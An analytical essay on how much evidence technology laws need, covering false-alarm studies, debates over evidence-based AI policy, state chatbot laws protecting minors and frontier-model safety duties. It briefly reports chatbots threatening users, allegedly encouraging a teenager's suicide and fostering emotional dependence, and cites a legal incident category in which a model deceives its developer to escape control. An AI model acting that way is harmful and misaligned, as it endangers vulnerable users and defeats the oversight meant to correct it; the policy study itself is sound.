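The lowest figure, four false alarms out of 88 alleged ones, comes from a report by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it and scientists were later highly confident that the risk did not exist. Of the 88 cases, 28 were real risks, including lung cancer from second-hand smoke, and 32 were undecided. In 11 cases no government had acted, in seven the critics had looked at only part of the risk, and six involved a trade-off between two risks. The remaining four were false alarms: a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize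 because of a leaf disease.

A commentary published by Cambridge Network objects that very little qualifies under this definition. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false, for example, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. If all the undecided cases and all the alarms without government action turned out to be false, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, or 53% of the 88 cases. Critics had picked the 88 to show that regulators overreact, so the cases are not a representative sample of all warnings. Hansen and Tickner's count is good evidence that such lists include many real dangers, but it doesn't show how often a new warning is right.

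Allan Mazur's count is a better guide, because an earlier researcher had listed the controversies without selecting for how they ended. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the 31 warnings were valid. With so few cases, the true share of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 59%. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were valid more often than those from officials or campaigners. Heavily hyped warnings were just as likely to be valid as others, so the lurid headlines that Grady and Castro collect are no evidence that the fears behind them were false.

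The highest figure comes from *The Global Warming Alarm*, in which Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong argue that warnings about climate change resemble past false alarms. They started with 71 proposed comparisons and kept 26. On his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed". Such a count can also wrongly include averted disasters as false forecasts.

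### What each kind of error costs

Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm, as with swine flu in 1976. Early that year, a new strain of flu infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford ordered vaccine for the whole population, and about 40 million people received it, but the epidemic never came. By December, doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the government stopped the programme.

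The 1957 flu killed about 70,000 Americans. If there was only a 1% chance of a repeat, and the vaccine prevented half the deaths, the programme would have saved 350 lives on average. However, one adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Officials never properly discussed this option, which would have prepared the country without exposing 40 million people to side effects.

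Acting late can do much more harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. The agency notes that the costs of prevention are visible, immediate and easy to assign, whereas the costs of inaction come later and fall on people who are harder to identify. This favours delay even when officials are honest. Both of the agency's reports mostly cover cases where action came late, so they cannot show how often early action would have been a mistake.

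Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms do less damage because governments can catch them quickly, but their own cases fit this poorly. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for about 20 years, the saccharin warning stayed on labels from 1977 until 2000, and South Korea's gaming curfew lasted a decade. Mazur adds that regulators who act on a false warning lose credibility when the next risk appears.

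### Why chemicals are a poor guide to screens

None of the 88 cases is about media content or the time people spend on media. Restrictions on media differ from environmental rules in ways that affect both kinds of error.

A chemical usually has a measurable dose, and scientists can test it on animals and look for a particular disease. The effects of media depend on the person, the content and what the person would otherwise be doing. Warnings about media are therefore harder to confirm or dismiss.

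Environmental rules also usually apply to producers. When a government bans lead in petrol, refineries stop adding it, and drivers have no reason to put it back. But teenagers have a reason to get round an age limit, so even a correct warning about screens may lead to a law that prevents little harm. Hansen and Tickner found that the costs of the four false alarms were mainly economic. Mistaken media rules can also reduce adults' privacy and their access to lawful speech.

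AI rules fall into both groups. A rule on how companies test their most capable models binds a few producers, much like a rule for refineries, but a rule meant to keep teenagers away from chatbots depends on whether teenagers comply.

### Strong evidence before strict rules

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He wanted rules rooted in "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had argued that little scientific evidence showed advanced models would cause mass casualties. That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued more carefully that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. They also wanted to know AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of existing tools such as search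 engines.

The earlier cases support some of this caution. South Korea and China limited children's gaming on weak evidence of harm, and the limits had no clear benefit. A law can also be hard to withdraw once companies have built their systems around it, as the age limit of 13 shows.

Bommasani's group wants governments to act in the meantime, and has recommended tests before release, more disclosure by companies, reports of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. Experts Newsom convened after the veto took a similar position in their June 2025 report on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). They accepted simulations, forecasts and lessons from other industries as evidence, as well as observed harm.

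The weakness of this position is that its supporters rarely say how much evidence is enough, so an opponent of a rule can always ask for one more study. A government could avoid this by announcing in advance which findings would trigger which rules, much as Zendle and colleagues decided how large a change would count as meaningful before they looked at the Chinese gaming data.

### Rules that produce evidence

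*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring strong evidence before regulating favours inaction because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they know more about AI systems' openly prejudiced answers than about their subtle biases. Many researchers also work for AI companies or receive money from them.

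Past experience is also a poor guide to harms that have not yet happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times safely before it broke apart in 1986. Even if the risk had been as high as 28% per flight, nine safe flights in a row would still have had a one in 20 chance of happening.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The tobacco story is a warning about companies that dispute good evidence, but it doesn't show that governments should act on weak evidence. Honest scientists also ask for more research, so similar wording proves little. Casper and colleagues do fairly complain that the 2024 article by Bommasani's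 group originally left out the business ties of five of its 17 authors, though several have since listed such ties in print.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

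One argument for requiring documentation concerns lawsuits. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since a victim's lawyer could use the document in court. A company that looks for risks and records them may therefore be worse off than one that doesn't look. If every developer has to keep records, and courts can compare them, careless companies lose that advantage.

Casper and colleagues say that the burden would be light, since leading developers have already promised to do much of this. Earlier laws suggest more caution. COPPA was also a process rule, and general-audience sites avoided its requirements by nominally banning children under 13. AI developers might avoid reporting duties by withdrawing a product or keeping a model just below the size at which the duties begin. But a rule that applies to a few large companies and requires nothing of their users should be much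 harder to evade than COPPA was.

The larger doubt is whether governments would use the evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* (2013) repeats the agency's earlier judgement that, in its case histories, a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. South Korea kept its gaming curfew for years after researchers published disappointing results. Process rules would help most where officials are willing to act but do not know enough.

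### Risks that nobody can calculate

In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) argues that governments should not ignore catastrophic AI risks just because nobody can put reliable numbers on them. He says governments have long acted on risks they could only roughly estimate, including pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. He is replying to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that there are no past data to check such estimates against.

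Tokson also thinks that rough estimates are possible. One can estimate the chances that AI will surpass humans in general ability, that such a system will pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that this will lead to human extinction, and then multiply them. AI already beats humans in many narrow tasks, and people have driven many other species extinct, so each step has some precedent. But the result depends heavily on the estimates. If each step has a 10% chance, the result is 0.1%, while a 50% chance for each gives 12.5%, which is 125 times as high. Such a calculation can show that the risk is worth taking seriously, but not how much to spend on reducing it.

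Tokson relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording. Both figures are alarming, but only one version of the question produced a majority.

For cases like this, Tokson recommends maximin, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This works well if regulation can only delay some benefits while inaction could end in disaster. It gives no clear answer if both choices could end in disaster, for example if slower AI development made a vaccine arrive too late in a pandemic. Tokson accepts that regulation could be wrong if its expected costs outweigh the harm it prevents. His more modest argument, that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing, is stronger.

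### Faster evidence

In a 2025 *Science* paper, Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias proposed ways to shorten the delay. The University of Cambridge summarises the problem they describe as a "negative feedback cycle" in which companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to university scientists, who lack money and data. Good evidence then arrives too late for regulators to use, so companies have little reason to fund more of it.

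Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harms from technology, as they already report car crashes and polluted rivers. Such registries can detect new problems early, but they can't show how common a problem is or what caused it. Suppose 50 million people use a chatbot, and 1 million of them (2%) would become depressed each year without it. If one in a thousand of those who became depressed blamed the chatbot and reported it, the registry would receive 1,000 reports a year even if the chatbot did no harm. The false alarm about vaccines and autism grew from a study of 12 children in which some parents or doctors had noticed symptoms soon after vaccination.

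Orben and Matias also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold for starting to test remedies. Researchers now often have to show that a technology causes harm before anyone tests a safer design. They would do both at once, and would lower the threshold further for companies that obstruct research or hide their own safety tests. That would give companies a reason to share data. Testing remedies early would also address whether they work, a question that legislators in the earlier cases mostly skipped. For example, a trial of a chatbot that ends long conversations at night could show whether users sleep better, even while researchers still disagree about how much harm chatbots do overall.

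### What the sides disagree about

Casper's and Bommasani's groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both favour testing, disclosure and incident reports now. Grady and Castro disagree with both, because the pause they propose would cover any new rule aimed at generative AI, even one meant only to gather information. The harder dispute is about bans, licences and other strict rules.

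How much evidence a rule needs depends partly on how much of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a feared harm would cost society $100 billion if it happened, and a rule against it would cost $2 billion either way. If the rule would prevent half of the harm, it is worth passing when the chance of the harm exceeds 4%. If it would prevent only a tenth, the chance has to exceed 20%. If it would prevent a hundredth, the rule costs more than it saves even if the harm is certain. People who debate AI policy argue mostly about whether the harm will happen. But earlier technology laws disappointed more often because they prevented little of the harm than because the fear was wrong, so lawmakers should also require evidence that a rule would work.

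Another question is who has to prove what. In the violent games case, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the state. Under the precautionary principle, which some critics of social media invoke, companies would have to prove that their products are safe, as drug companies must. Orben considers the principle too extreme for technology in general because it can block useful inventions and ignores their benefits. Since AI companies hold most of the data on how people use their systems, it makes sense to require them to produce evidence, even if the government still has to justify a ban. Restrictions on what people may read or say need the strongest justification, because a mistake harms users as well as companies.

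The sides also disagree about whether people can learn anything by waiting. They can learn about common harms if someone is studying them, but very little about rare disasters. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI poses no risk of catastrophe and that it poses a 1% risk each year. After five years without a catastrophe, they should lower their probability that the risk is real only from 50% to 49%. They would learn far more from tests of what models can do and from reports of near misses.

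Waiting can also make a later rule more expensive. Orben cites the philosopher David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are clear, society has built so much around it that controlling it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct. Orben suggests that expert panels recommend rules early, before the evidence is complete, while other researchers monitor the effects and propose changes. Governments may ignore those proposals, but if a law expired after a few years unless legislators renewed it, they would have to look at the results, and its supporters would have to show that it had worked.

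## Applying the record to AI chatbot and frontier model laws

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. They advise lawmakers to identify the exact harm and then the company or person best placed to prevent it. Chatbot laws protect children and vulnerable adults from programs that hold conversations with them. These laws are much like limits on games and social media, because they too depend on what millions of young people do on their phones. Frontier model laws are more like pollution rules for a handful of factories, because they put duties on the few companies that build the most capable models. They aim to prevent disasters that may never happen.

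### Laws to protect minors from chatbots

California regulates "companion chatbots", AI systems that give human-like answers and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. The definition covers apps sold as virtual friends and probably some general assistants such as ChatGPT. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if users might think otherwise, and must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break.

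When Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law, he vetoed a stricter one. The California Assembly's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that technology groups had lobbied aggressively on both bills. Newsom feared that AB 1064 would in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

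Less than a year later, he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which goes much further than SB 243 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, a child's session can last no more than an hour, and total use of one operator's chatbots no more than two hours a day. The chatbot cannot send notifications or remember past conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, expressing romantic interest in them or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. They must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and later pay for independent audits.

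Other states are legislating just as quickly. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all 12 state companion chatbot laws passed by September 2026 require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a plan for users in crisis. Ten of the 12 add duties for minors. Connecticut's law resembles the bill that Newsom vetoed. In October, New York passed another law banning 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors from January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced in 2026.

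### What lawsuits and company figures can show

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide in 2025 at age 16. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI disputes liability, and no court had ruled on the allegations as of September, according to *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026). *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release from the bill's sponsors, nevertheless stated as fact that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

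Lawsuits can bring out conversation logs and internal documents that no researcher could get. These are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote and what the company knew, but they don't show how often such conversations happen or whether the person would have died anyway. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so at that rate about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many families would find conversations about suicide on the person's phone. But if ChatGPT raised the risk by just 1%, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, and they would not be detectable in national statistics.

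Company data, by contrast, cover all users but reveal little about causes. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week. People in crisis may turn to ChatGPT because it is available, so the figure measures how many people need a good answer rather than how many the chatbot harmed. OpenAI could learn more by giving randomly chosen users a more cautious version of the model and comparing their outcomes with those of other users, but outsiders cannot run that experiment.

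### What the trials show

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to the experiments in which people gave up Facebook. The trial recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT regularly and paid a random half to stop using AI assistants for two weeks. The others stopped for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met more people in person. The effect is about as large as the gain in well-being from leaving Facebook.

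A browser extension checked whether participants kept to the break, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports. About 81% of the two-week group did. However, Dolan (2026) notes in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the team had planned the study to detect an effect three times as large, and changed its planned analysis. The original analysis gave similar estimates. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero.

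The participants mostly used ChatGPT for work and errands, and some said that during the break they asked other people for help instead. If that explains the result, the harm comes from replacing small everyday contacts with a chatbot, which the chatbot laws do not address. A two-hour daily limit would not affect someone who uses an assistant for 15 minutes a day, the minimum for joining the trial.

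Trials of chatbots as companions have found little harm or benefit. A Canadian-led team assigned nearly 300 new university students to text a stranger, chat with a supportive AI companion or write a sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only texting a person made students less lonely, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

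The largest of these trials cannot show whether using a chatbot harms people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to nine ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it for longer were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, and lonely people may chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a related paper by OpenAI and MIT, lists the team's preregistered questions, which compare voice with text and personal topics with other topics, not use with non-use.

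Some chatbots seem to help their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that people given the well-being app Flourish reported better moods after six weeks than the comparison group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from trying to treat a child's mental health, unless federal regulators oversee the chatbot as a medical device. This will probably block some bad advice, but it could also deprive children of some useful support.

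None of these trials tests the claim behind the laws, that chatbots drive a few vulnerable young people to harm themselves. The trials lasted weeks, and apparently none studied children. If a chatbot led one user in 10,000 to self-harm, a trial with 1,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including even one case. Small average effects therefore do not rule out severe harm to a few people, just as small changes in average gaming could hide a large benefit to addicted players. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* analysis says that many studies point to chatbots' addictive nature and the need for further research.

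### How the earlier problems could return

A company can avoid most of Adam's Law by barring minors. It must then only check ages and publish a description of how it does so (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). General websites responded to COPPA by barring children, and children lied about their ages. California has made lying harder by requiring operators to determine every user's age or treat all users as children. Under the proposed rules, a typed birthdate will not be enough when children use a chatbot in a browser. In apps, however, the operator relies on a signal from the phone, based on the age that someone entered when setting it up. Parents who helped their children join Facebook could also enter a false age on the phone.

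The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a teenager who reaches two hours on one chatbot can open another. China's gaming rule avoided this by setting the same hour for every game. Coverage may also be incomplete. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording in state laws that would exempt some of their key products. Exemptions can weaken a law, as when South Korea's gaming curfew left out phones just as teenagers were moving to them.

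Regulators may also struggle to find the smaller operators. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analysis lists the number of operators the law will cover as unknown, and puts the number of companion apps worldwide at more than 100. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no independent audit until 2032, so many companion apps are exempt from the checks that apply to the largest companies. If large companies make their chatbots duller for children, some children will probably move to these apps, as some viewers moved to pornography sites without age checks.

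Cautious companies could also restrict more than the law requires. The law covers "severe" emotional harm to a reasonable child, a standard that business groups call highly subjective in the *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026). Penalties reach $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. FOSTA combined a vague rule with heavy penalties, and Craigslist closed its lawful personal ads. A chatbot company might similarly block teenagers from any conversation about sadness. Adam's Law reduces this risk by allowing chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, bullying and neglect.

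New York requires chatbot providers to delete the data they use to check ages once they have finished. This avoids a mistake in South Korea's identity rule, which required websites to keep such data, though New York's legislators may not have had earlier laws in mind.

### Duties on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. These developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who warn about serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose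 models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

These laws avoid several of the problems that weakened the earlier ones. They bind a few large companies that regulators can easily find, and users have nothing to circumvent. The companies already do some of what the laws require. But SB 53 defines a frontier model partly by how much computation it took to train. As training methods improve, a very capable model can fall below that threshold without anyone trying to evade the law.

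Researchers can only measure whether companies follow their plans, find dangers and fix them, because counting disasters won't show whether these laws work. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year and a law halved it, detecting the difference by comparing the periods before and after the law would take thousands of years of data on each side.

Incident reports are the obvious source of evidence, but California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require that someone has already been harmed. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control and so raises the risk of catastrophe, clearly covers near misses. The count may therefore be close to zero in most years whether or not the law works. A rise may reflect more incidents or more honest reporting, a problem researchers also faced with Iowa's bullying law.

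Outside testers could help separate the two. Suppose a company reports 20 incidents in a year, and independent testers find 10, four of which the company had reported. The company's reports then cover about 40% of incidents, so the true number is about 50. This works only if testers and companies are equally likely to find each kind of incident, but even a rough reporting rate would show whether a rising count reflects more incidents or more complete reporting.

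### When a law is worth its cost

Four quantities decide whether a law is worth passing: the chance that the harm claim is true (*p*), the share of the harm that the law would remove (*e*), the size of the harm (*H*) and the cost of the law, including its side harms (*C*). The law is worth its cost if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

The table shows how likely the harm claim has to be if *H* is 100 and *C* is 10. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real law.

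| Share of harm removed (*e*) | Chance that the harm is real (*p*) must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the law would break even only if the harm were certain. Halving *e* weakens the case for a law as much as halving *p*, so doubts about the remedy deserve as much attention as doubts about the harm. Someone who is sure that chatbots harm children should still oppose a law that they think would remove only 8% of the harm, because its expected benefit (1 × 0.08 × 100 = 8) is less than its cost. If they saw only a 25% chance that chatbots harm children but expected the law to remove half of the harm, they should support it, because the expected benefit (0.25 × 0.5 × 100 = 12.5) would exceed the cost.

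The earlier laws suggest a realistic range for *e*. Bullying in American schools and adults' viewing of pornography in American states each fell by about a tenth, and visits to pornography sites in the UK fell by about a third. If harm fell in proportion, a law as effective as the British one would need a *p* above 0.3, and a law as effective as the American ones would fall short at any *p*. A chatbot law could do better if it made companies fix the product, because a teenager has no reason to get round a chatbot's refusal to encourage self-harm unless they want that encouragement. Crisis protocols and limits on romantic role-play may therefore have a higher *e* than time limits.

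For catastrophic risks, *H* is so large that a law can be worth its cost even if it removes very little of the harm. If *H* is 100,000, *p* is 1% and *C* is 10, the law needs to remove only 1% of the harm to break even, and hardly anyone could rule that out. But *e* can also be negative. FOSTA and the Backpage seizure pushed sex advertising abroad, where police could not easily reach it. A frontier law could similarly push development towards less careful companies, or discourage staff from writing down dangers that they would then have to report. If the law is equally likely to remove 1% of the harm or add 1%, its expected benefit is zero however large *H* is, and it still costs 10.

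A large *H* therefore makes evidence about *e* more valuable. With the same figures, a law that removes 5% of the harm prevents an expected 50, and one that removes 1% prevents 10. If a legislature has time for only one, choosing the less effective law prevents an expected 40 less harm, which is four times the law's cost.

### Passing, waiting and reviewing

When nobody knows *e*, a government can also wait for evidence. Take the first illustration again, with *H* at 100 and *C* at 10, both spread evenly over ten years. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *e* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0. A working law then gains 2.5 a year and costs 1, while a useless one gains nothing and still costs 1.

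| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Pass the law for ten years | 2.5 |
| Wait two years for another state's results, then pass the law only if it works there | 6.0 |
| Pass the law now and repeal it after two years if it does not work | 6.5 |

Passing a law now and reviewing it comes out best only if the legislature repeals the law if it fails. If the chance of repeal is below about 88%, waiting is better. South Korea kept its gaming curfew for years after the first disappointing evaluations, so an ordinary promise to review a law is probably not enough. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would come much closer to the 6.5.

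Waiting produces evidence only if another state acts and measures the results. It also helps little with catastrophic risks, because a few years without a catastrophe show almost nothing about whether a law works. But the case for testing a law somewhere first is stronger if it can cause side harms that repeal cannot undo, such as a leak of identity documents.

### Questions for a harm claim

Each question in the table comes from a case in which legislators did not ask it, or did not get a good answer.

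| Question | Earlier case | Answer for chatbot limits |
|---|---|---|
| Does the effect survive better studies? | Violent games' correlation with aggression fell from 0.19 to between 0.06 and 0.11 in studies over time | The few trials find small average effects |
| Did researchers measure the harm that the law targets? | Studies of violent games measured noise blasts, not assaults | Trials measure loneliness, and the laws target self-harm |
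| Will the law reach the people most at risk? | South Korea's heaviest players played more under the curfew | A determined teenager can switch chatbots |
| What is a company's cheapest way to comply? | General sites banned under-13s on paper | Bar minors and check ages |
| Where will users go? | Other sites regained 73% of the lost sex ads | Probably smaller companion apps |
| What could the remedy expose or take away? | A breach in South Korea exposed data that the identity rule made sites keep | Identity data, and chatbots that help |
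| What result would show that the law had failed? | Researchers set a threshold before they analysed Chinese gaming data | California's laws name none |

The same questions apply to frontier models, but the answers differ. The easiest way to comply with a duty to publish a safety plan is to write a vague one, which is why Illinois's audits matter. Users have no alternative to switch to, but development might move to companies below the size limits. The second question is the hardest because the laws target what someone will do with a model, while tests show what it can do under test conditions.

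### Designing a law so that its effects can be measured

Researchers could have evaluated the earlier laws far better if legislators had planned for a survey before each law began, start dates that differed between places or groups, access to company data, and a fixed date for deciding whether to keep the law. The table shows which of these provisions four current AI laws include.

| Law | Baseline | Staggered start | Data access | Review date |
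|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | None | Only because other states acted later | Public counts of crisis referrals | None |
| Adam's Law | None | Later audits for smaller companies | Public summaries, confidential audit reports | None |
| California SB 53 | None | Other states later, but mostly the same companies | Yearly anonymised summaries | Yearly check of definitions, not of effects |
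| EU AI Act | None | Duties begin in stages | Mostly through regulators | Regular reviews |

SB 243 shows how a reporting duty can fail to produce useful evidence. From July 2027, operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The first reports will cover 2026, when the law was already in force, so there will be no earlier reports to compare them with. The counts also depend on both how many users are in crisis and how many of them the company detects. If 10,000 users are in crisis and a company detects 40% of them, it makes 4,000 referrals. If 6,000 are in crisis the next year and the company detects 80%, referrals rise to 4,800 although fewer people need help. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that the law does not say which ones.

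Adam's Law will produce better evidence, but most of it won't be public. Auditors must describe how companies tested whether their protections work, which is the evidence on *e* that was missing in the earlier cases. But the state's attorney general can get the full report only for cause, and must keep it confidential. *AB 2023 (Wicks and Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a parallel bill in the California Assembly, would have given researchers access to audit data and required yearly public reports, but neither provision made it into the final law. Cost may be one reason, since the Senate Appropriations Committee had warned that a yearly report on the audits would be expensive.

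The 12 state laws offer an unplanned experiment, because three are in force and nine begin in 2027. A difference-in-differences study could compare these states with those that have no law. But companies may change their chatbots nationwide, as YouTube changed children's videos worldwide. The comparison states would then get the protections too, and the laws would appear to have no effect. Researchers would need to know which features each company turned on in each state, and only the companies have that information.

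California could avoid this problem by asking large companies to phase in the limits on memory and session length over a few months, in randomly chosen accounts. It would probably have to change the law to allow that, because both limits begin on 1 July 2027 for every operator that admits children. A baseline survey is simpler. The state has until July 2027 to ask teenagers about their chatbot use and wellbeing, as Australia did just before its social media limit began. The survey should also cover social media, because Newsom signed limits on teenagers' "addictive" social media alongside the chatbot law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). If both take effect at about the same time, researchers will struggle to tell which law caused any improvement.

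The EU's AI Act has the most formal process for learning from experience. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, describe how it combines reporting duties and regular reviews with "sandboxes", in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. They argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because companies and regulators work out what a rule means by applying it, and fixing the details too early would stop that learning. A sandbox also lets companies ask a regulator what a vague rule means, so they are less likely to overreact to it, as Craigslist did with FOSTA. But sandboxes mainly teach regulators how companies can comply, so someone still has to find out whether compliance reduces harm.

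### Whether lessons from children's media apply to catastrophic risk

Supporters of frontier laws can object that none of this history involves harm comparable to a catastrophe. The earlier laws mostly failed because teenagers and other users got around them, and frontier laws do not depend on users' compliance. The earlier harms were also modest, so a failed law did little damage, whereas failing to prevent a catastrophe could kill millions of people. And governments could learn from their mistakes in regulating gaming, but may not get a second chance with a dangerous AI system.

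The low success rate of laws on children's media is a poor guide to how well rules that bind a few companies will work. The pollution rules that Harrington and colleagues studied are a better guide. Those rules often worked, but agencies tended to overestimate their benefits, partly because of poor compliance. With AI, as with earlier technologies, whether something causes harm and whether a law would reduce that harm are separate questions. A person can believe that advanced AI might kill millions and still doubt that a published safety plan would prevent it.

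The lack of a second chance is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but not to skip measurement. Inexpensive rules that reveal what companies are doing pass the test above even if they remove very little risk. Within a year, regulators can check whether companies follow their own plans, whether staff report problems, and whether auditors catch faults planted to test them. If auditors miss most of the planted faults, legislators will know the law is weak without waiting for a disaster.
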